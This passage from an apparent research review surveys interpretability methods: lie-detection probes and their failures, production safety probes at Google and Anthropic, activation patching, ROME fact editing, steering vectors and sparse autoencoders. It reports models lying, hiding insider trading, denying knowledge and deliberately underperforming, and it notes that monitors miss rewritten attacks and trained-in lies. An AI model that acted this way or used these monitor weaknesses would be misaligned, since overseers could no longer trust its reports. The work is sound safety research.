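They also reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. It pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of averaging them into one score per answer. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

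More varied tests exposed a larger problem. Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models generated. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues compared the benchmark's probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, with one they trained the same way at layer 40.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
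|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stating false facts on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hiding insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning to do so | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of the answers to hazardous questions | 0.12 | 0.94 |

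A score of 0.12 is much worse than guessing, since it means an honest answer outscored a lie 88% of the time. Moving the probe to layer 40 fixed this but broke the detection of insider trading. Someone who had tested only one of these kinds of lie could have confidently chosen a layer that fails on the other.

The AUROC of 0.94 also overstates how well the probe detects lies. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies. Its ranking may largely reflect wording, since 125 of the lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies,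 the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.73.

They then built a direction meant to capture whether the model knows the answer. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. On identically worded replies, this direction scored 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, higher than nearly all random directions. It barely beat them for Qwen and did not beat them for Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so differences in topic may explain part of even the better results.

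Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a Mistral model. Their logistic probes, trained on a separate set of lies, scored 0.13 and 0.14 on denials of hazardous knowledge at two depths. A probe trained on some of the benchmark's examples, using activations taken after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the rest. More complicated probes did not help consistently. Training on other lies had picked out the wrong direction, even though the activations contained the information needed to separate the two groups. That information may have been little more than the wording of the replies.

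Failures like these can occur even when different kinds of lie share a representation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. But one probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on a narrow set of examples had not found.

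Some researchers have made probes transfer better by changing how they choose the training material or the directions the probe uses. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts used. Matching the instructions to the type of deception raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, although they picked the best match after seeing the results. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used a language model to select the main directions in the training activations that seemed relevant to deception in general, and kept only those. This closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable score on insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

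*Rift* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its probe, trained only on English lies, separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and lied because someone told them to, so the result does not address the harder cases in Liars' Bench.

Cooney and colleagues studied lying that comes from training. They suspected that many existing models with planted behaviours did not believe what they denied, so a detector that found no lie might be right. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One had learned that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

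When the lies came from a prompt, detection improved with model capability across 31 models, the largest with a trillion parameters. On the trained models, detection mostly failed. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, which read the activations as the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples where the belief was visible in that reasoning.

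The Apollo probe also did poorly when a prompt made the original model hide the user's gender, with no extra training, so fine-tuning was not the whole cause of its poor results. The newer probe did well on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is a more likely explanation for its decline. Training can make activation monitors unreliable, so a probe that worked on one version of a model needs to be tested again on the next.

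### Probes in deployed systems

Even an accurate probe is hard to use alone when the events it detects are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 deceptive messages and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common lies are. Current lie probes are also weaker than the one in this example. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

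A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a slower classifier reviews the flagged messages and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 deceptive messages and 100 honest ones remain. This works only if the second classifier does not misclassify the same honest messages as the probe.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described systems of this kind in January 2026. They use probes to find requests for dangerous help. This is easier than finding lies because people can label the examples by reading them, without having to establish what the model believes. The probes also add little computation, since they reuse activations the model already computes.

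In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The team's preferred design scores short windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It was trained only on short prompts but missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

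| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, attacks rewritten to avoid detection | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

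The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the window probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts on which the probe's scores were least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, but the rewritten attacks remain a serious weakness.

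*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for keeping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations while it writes and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those were presumably harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. People paid to break it made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability.

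Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their classifiers made the same mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. This helps explain why adding the probe improved detection. It is also evidence that activations supplied something the text-based classifiers had missed, although it does not show what that was.

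### What would show that a model uses the information

A filter can work well even if nobody knows what its probe responds to, but explaining why a model lied requires more than an accurate probe. Two experiments show how much detection and control can differ.

Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions in Llama 3.3 70B that detected a new set of lies almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971. They computed the first by subtracting activations recorded while the model played honest characters from those recorded while it played deceptive ones. The second came from a trained probe. They added each direction to the model's activations in 27 role-plays where it had an embarrassing fact to hide. The first direction cut the average disclosure score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.20. The probe's direction lowered it by only 0.09, which could have been chance. Even the larger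 effect may have come from the model adopting the deceptive characters' way of speaking, and it was measured by having one AI system score one answer per role-play.

Ying and colleagues found a similar difference between detection and steering. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth made Llama favour correct answers more strongly, but steering with the general direction, which detected falsehoods across all their datasets, made it slightly worse at this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports cases where success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

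A probe can therefore justify a claim that an answer resembles known lies, for the models and kinds of lie on which researchers have validated it. Cooney and colleagues think this may be enough for lie detectors to contribute to an audit alongside other tools, but they consider current methods far from able to support a confident claim that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. A probe that flags an answer also does not show why the model gave it, because the probe may be responding to the answer's wording, its topic or a role the model is playing.

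Researchers could test whether one kind of lie depends on the information a probe finds by comparing two versions of a model that both answer a question with "I do not know", when only one has learned the answer. A probe that separated the two versions could not be relying on the words or the topic. The researchers would then remove the probe's direction from the activations. If this made the version that had learned the answer more likely to give it, while removing random directions did not, and its other abilities survived, that would be good evidence that the lie depended on the information the probe had found. If the probe still worked but removing its direction had no effect, the probe would be useful for detecting the lie, but the model would not need that information in order to lie.

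## Does changing a model's internals show how it works?

A probe only reads activations. To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change a component inside the model and check whether its answer changes. If it does, they might conclude that the component can affect the answer, that it does affect the answer when the model runs normally, or that it is the reason the model gave that answer. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and it is easy to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence of the others.

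### Tracing a fact through the network

Activation patching often involves three runs. In the clean run, the model receives an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the investigator records its activations. In the corrupted run, the investigator damages the input so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The last run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single activation to its clean value. The investigator then calculates how much of the lost probability came back:

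recovery = (P restored − P corrupted) ÷ (P clean − P corrupted)

The probability of "Seattle" might be 0.92 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.47 after the activation is restored. The restoration then recovers 0.45 of the lost 0.90, or 50%, so the activation carried information that the corruption had destroyed.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure, which they called causal tracing, to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of each sentence, then restored one activation at a time, testing every layer and token position. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Activations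 just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the importance of this earlier site was a new discovery.

The MLPs seemed to matter more than attention at the subject's last token. Restoring their contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

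### Writing a new fact into the weights

If a middle-layer MLP recalls a fact, changing its weights should change what it recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a store of key-value pairs. A key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes a subject, and its value is the vector the matrix outputs.

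To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k by averaging the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of "Space Needle" in several short texts. It then searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it updates the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix, W′ is the new one, and v − Wk is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the one the model currently produces. C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated C by multiplying each key by its own transpose over a sample of Wikipedia. The transpose, written ᵀ, turns a column of numbers into a row, so the expression before the division sign is a matrix and the one after it is a single number.

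For example, suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the edit gives W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The new matrix maps k to (0, 1), as intended, but it also changes the output for the nearby key (0.8, 0.6) from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

For any key x, the edit adds the correction v − Wk multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here s is 1 for the edited key, 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for (0, 1). If the model represents another Seattle landmark with a similar key, an edit to the Space Needle will partly apply to that landmark too.

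C is meant to limit such side effects, but it can only shift them towards rarer keys. Suppose keys along (0.8, 0.6) are very common in ordinary text, so that C = [[6.76, 4.32], [4.32, 4.24]]. Then s for (0.8, 0.6) falls from 0.8 to 0.19, but s for (0, 1), which the first version of the edit did not affect, becomes −1.02.

ROME looked very precise in its first tests. On 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

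### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. If tracing had found where the model stores a fact, edits should have worked best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

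The tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Many of the facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

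Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit. One, designed to resemble tracing, makes the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing did somewhat predict the success of that edit, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Causal tracing may correctly show where information flows in a normal run, but a successful edit does not confirm this, because the edit would probably have worked in other layers too. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit could add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle" without changing the weights that recall Seattle.

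### Whether edits spread and last

Someone who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also conclude that it was in France. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits to a model often lack these "ripple effects". *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) notes that newer methods can reliably update a single fact but still often fail on questions that combine it with another. It also identifies components in the middle and late layers that matter for such questions but stay inactive when the model recalls one fact, so an edit designed around simple recall can miss them.

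Early tests also overstated how well edits worked on simple questions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B. Previous studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but when the edited model had to answer as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%, with ROME reaching 58.5%.

Much of the gap came from a testing practice called teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token. Suppose the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model would have started with a different first name. The tester supplies "Horacio" anyway, and the model gets credit for producing "Coppola". Testers also cut off each response at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. Under realistic conditions, success fell to about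 10% after 1,000 sequential edits.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) compares weight editing with SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. AlphaEdit is a newer weight-editing method related to ROME.

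| Method | Edited question | Same question reworded | Questions that depend on the edit | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| ROME, edits in sequence | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit, edits in sequence | 46.0% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| SCR, edits in sequence | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

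AlphaEdit's 8% on unrelated questions is about half the unedited model's score, which was already low. ROME did far more damage, even with one edit. After 100 edits, ROME also reduced accuracy on maths problems almost to zero, while AlphaEdit barely changed it. In some cases the edited model started with the right token and then reasoned back to the old fact.

Ren and colleagues suggest that edits do so much harm because activations hardly vary along some directions. A change of 0.01 is 1% of the usual variation in a direction where activations typically vary by 1, but ten times the usual variation where they typically vary by 0.001. Larger relative changes generally went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, though not for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that others can test.

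Newer methods lose old edits more slowly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a model after 1,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit did fairly well on the last 200 edits but much worse on the first 200. The paper's own method, GLIME, scored higher throughout and was much better at applying old edits in new contexts.

Later training can also undo an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning often weakened edits, usually more in smaller models and when it updated all the weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that ordinary facts survive fine-tuning better because a model learns them from many wordings and stores them across layers, while an edit concentrates a fact in one place and often relies on one wording.

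Other results from 2026 are mixed. *MedKIT* (2026) found that some editing methods greatly improved performance on the task used for the update but helped much less on more demanding tasks. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The method changes stored vectors for particular short word sequences and penalises large changes to vectors that other text often uses. This result suggests that side effects depend heavily on how much other text uses the edited weights.

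If an edit has really replaced one of a model's beliefs with another, the model should give consistent answers to rewordings and follow-up questions. If its answers are inconsistent, the edit may have only changed the model's responses to a narrow set of inputs.

### Steering vectors

Contrastive activation addition is a common way to compute a steering vector. It starts with questions that each have two answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. The researcher records the activation at the answer token for each answer. The vector s is the average difference between the two groups of activations, as in the simpler kind of lie probe. The researcher then adds λs to the residual stream at the same layer, where λ sets the strength. Anthropic's team subtracted a vector of this general kind in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

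*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. On average, the vectors made the answer matching the behaviour more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

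Steering worked best when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. If two questions give differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average, (1, 0), is close to both. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but it is far from both. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

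Even a vector that works may not be the direction the model uses. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviours using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors performed about equally well, but their cosine similarity was sometimes as low as 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Steering also affects more than its target. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared methods for making a model express a chosen concept, such as by adding a vector or by describing the concept in the prompt. These are the changes they measured in Gemma 2 2B, on scales that run from 0 to 2:

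| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Learned direction with variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The study tested two Gemma models and combined eleven measures of side effects. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the difference-of-means vector produced about the same gain, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

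The geometry of steering vectors is of limited use for predicting such effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affected one another in three models. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. For some pairs, steering towards behaviour A increased B, while steering towards B reduced A. Another method in the paper forecast many of the effects.

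Steering can also cause side effects when it is applied to the wrong tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points. The method steered any token that fell on the wrong side of an honesty threshold, and neutral tokens often did. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to steer toward compassion.

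### Interventions that create their own pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the expected output and still work in a way the model never does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that replace an activation along only one direction. If p and p′ are the projections of the original and replacement activations onto a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

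h + (p′ − p)v

They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output always equals the third.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. However, the third unit still holds 1, and the extra 4 comes entirely from the second unit, which is never active in normal use. Because the direction includes both of the first two units, a difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, activates the second.

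Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that introduce Mary and John together and then have John hand something to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They searched one MLP layer and, separately, the residual stream for information about the order of the names, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradients to find a direction that has the desired effect when patched. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

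| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP normally carried the name order, replacing its whole activation should have changed the model's preference at least as much as replacing one direction. Instead, replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. The researchers could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

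ROME may work in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues showed that its edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction, and that these interventions almost stopped working without the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing had not identified.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third unit of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues had accepted as the genuine route. When they removed the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores, the patch from 1 to 5 gave only 1.8, so the test rejects a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that natural activations often vary along directions that later layers ignore,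 so a faithful direction may include them.

They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift was still large for a single component, since several usually contribute to an answer. The reply is convincing as an argument against using the decomposition as the only test, but it does less to explain why replacing the whole MLP activation failed. The MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch may have changed only one of them, though Makelov and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be common.

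More recent work has tried to find out how often interventions give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods pushed activations outside their natural range even when the model's behaviour looked right. To learn when this matters, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful patch had depended on them.

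On a pronoun task ("he" or "she"), when DAS could use any of three kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through that pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Checking whether the patched activations looked normal did not help distinguish misleading patches from genuine ones. In the pronoun task, the misleading patches produced activations closer to natural ones.

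A more successful check limited later neurons to the values they take in normal runs and measured how much of the answer survived. It did well except on misleading patches that kept each neuron within its normal range but combined the values in unusual ways. It caught no more than 2.6% of those. In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, but pathways that rely on unusual combinations could still be common because it misses nearly all of them. When the researchers barred DAS from using the most obvious directions, the check flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. These may be natural examples of the problem, but there was no planted answer to check them against.

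### From changing an output to explaining it

A hidden pathway that works reliably and has tolerable side effects may be good enough for controlling a model, but not for explaining how the model normally works.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The component can change the output | Changing it changes the answer, and random changes of the same size do not |
| It does so in normal operation | It carries the relevant information on ordinary prompts, other components write and read that information, and swapping in its natural value from another prompt has the expected effect |
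| It is the reason for the output | All of the above, and the model follows this explanation on new prompts where rival explanations predict something else |

The results for the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small support only the claim that changing it can change the output. There is better evidence that the residual-stream direction plays a role in the model's normal operation. Its values clearly separate the two name orders, and attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task write to it. The later heads that determine the name are most sensitive to a direction whose cosine similarity with this one is 0.78, while two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

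This direction helps explain why the model chose "Mary" over "John", but not why it produced a name at all, because both versions of the prompt call for one. These sentences also can't confirm the broader explanation, that the model avoids the repeated name, because the repeated name is always the most recent one. A model that avoided the last name it had read would give the same answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations with sentences in which the repeated name is not the most recent. They would need to patch the name signal in those sentences too, since the model might reach the same answer through a different mechanism.

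## Can a network be broken into parts people understand?

Reverse-engineering a network requires deciding what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they come with the network. For years, most researchers thought neurons were too muddled to study one at a time, so they built tools to extract better parts. In October 2026, one of the people who first reported this problem argued that the neurons had been readable all along.

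### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes by applying its first matrix and then a nonlinear function. Because that function acts on each number separately, researchers had some reason to hope that each neuron would stand for something.

Many neurons were hard to interpret. In the image network InceptionV1, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Hardly any neurons in the network's last layer made sense, and neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 in 2023, and that the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata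 had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in very small networks. Suppose a model has to store three features in a vector with only two entries. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

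The model stores an input by adding up the directions of its active features. To read a feature back, it projects the stored vector onto that feature's direction. A function called a ReLU then sets the result to zero if it is negative.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
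| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the readout is perfect. With two, both are read at half strength, and with three they cancel out. Whether this arrangement works well depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%, and the model would do better to store two features accurately and drop the third.

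Elhage and colleagues found that training leads to roughly this choice. Their networks had to reproduce an input x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the features' directions and b is a learned offset. When features were often active, a network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a language model could in principle represent far more features than it has neurons. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

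Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they are perpendicular and fit into two neurons, but both neurons respond to both features. A rotation would give each feature its own neuron. Under superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because there are more features than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train for this purpose on activations from a large amount of text. For an activation h, it computes

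f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f that is much longer than h, in which most entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each entry of f sets how much of that direction to add. Training reduces

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few entries.

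The penalty affects which features an SAE finds. Suppose w₁ in the example above means "red" and w₂ means "triangle", so a red triangle produces (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with one entry for each concept rebuilds this vector by setting both entries to 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so a dedicated "red triangle" entry would rebuild it with a penalty of only λ. If red triangles are common and the dictionary has room, training favours the dedicated entry, even if the model itself represents only redness and shape.

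To label an entry, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then give the label to another language model, which predicts where the entry will be active in new text, and score the label by how accurate those predictions are. A label made this way describes what activates the entry but not what later layers do with it.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on the 512 neurons of the one-layer model and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. When the researchers strongly amplified an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge,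 Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. SAEs also worked on image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had found in single neurons, and that they split some polysemantic neurons into more coherent features.

### How SAEs did in tests

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and what it leaves out affects the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, which shows a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 as equal to one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse.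 Tracing a computation through several layers means inserting several SAEs, which may do still more damage.

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's original activations did this almost perfectly. A probe that could use only one SAE entry could not fit the training examples. With about 20 entries it fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the ordinary probe, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information the task required. The team made SAEs a lower priority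 as a result.

*AxBench* (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts taken from existing SAE labels. For steering, a language model judged whether each response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined these into a score from 0 to 2. Across two Gemma models, prompting averaged 0.89, a difference-of-means vector 0.24 and SAE entries 0.17. SAEs were also worse than difference of means at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.94.

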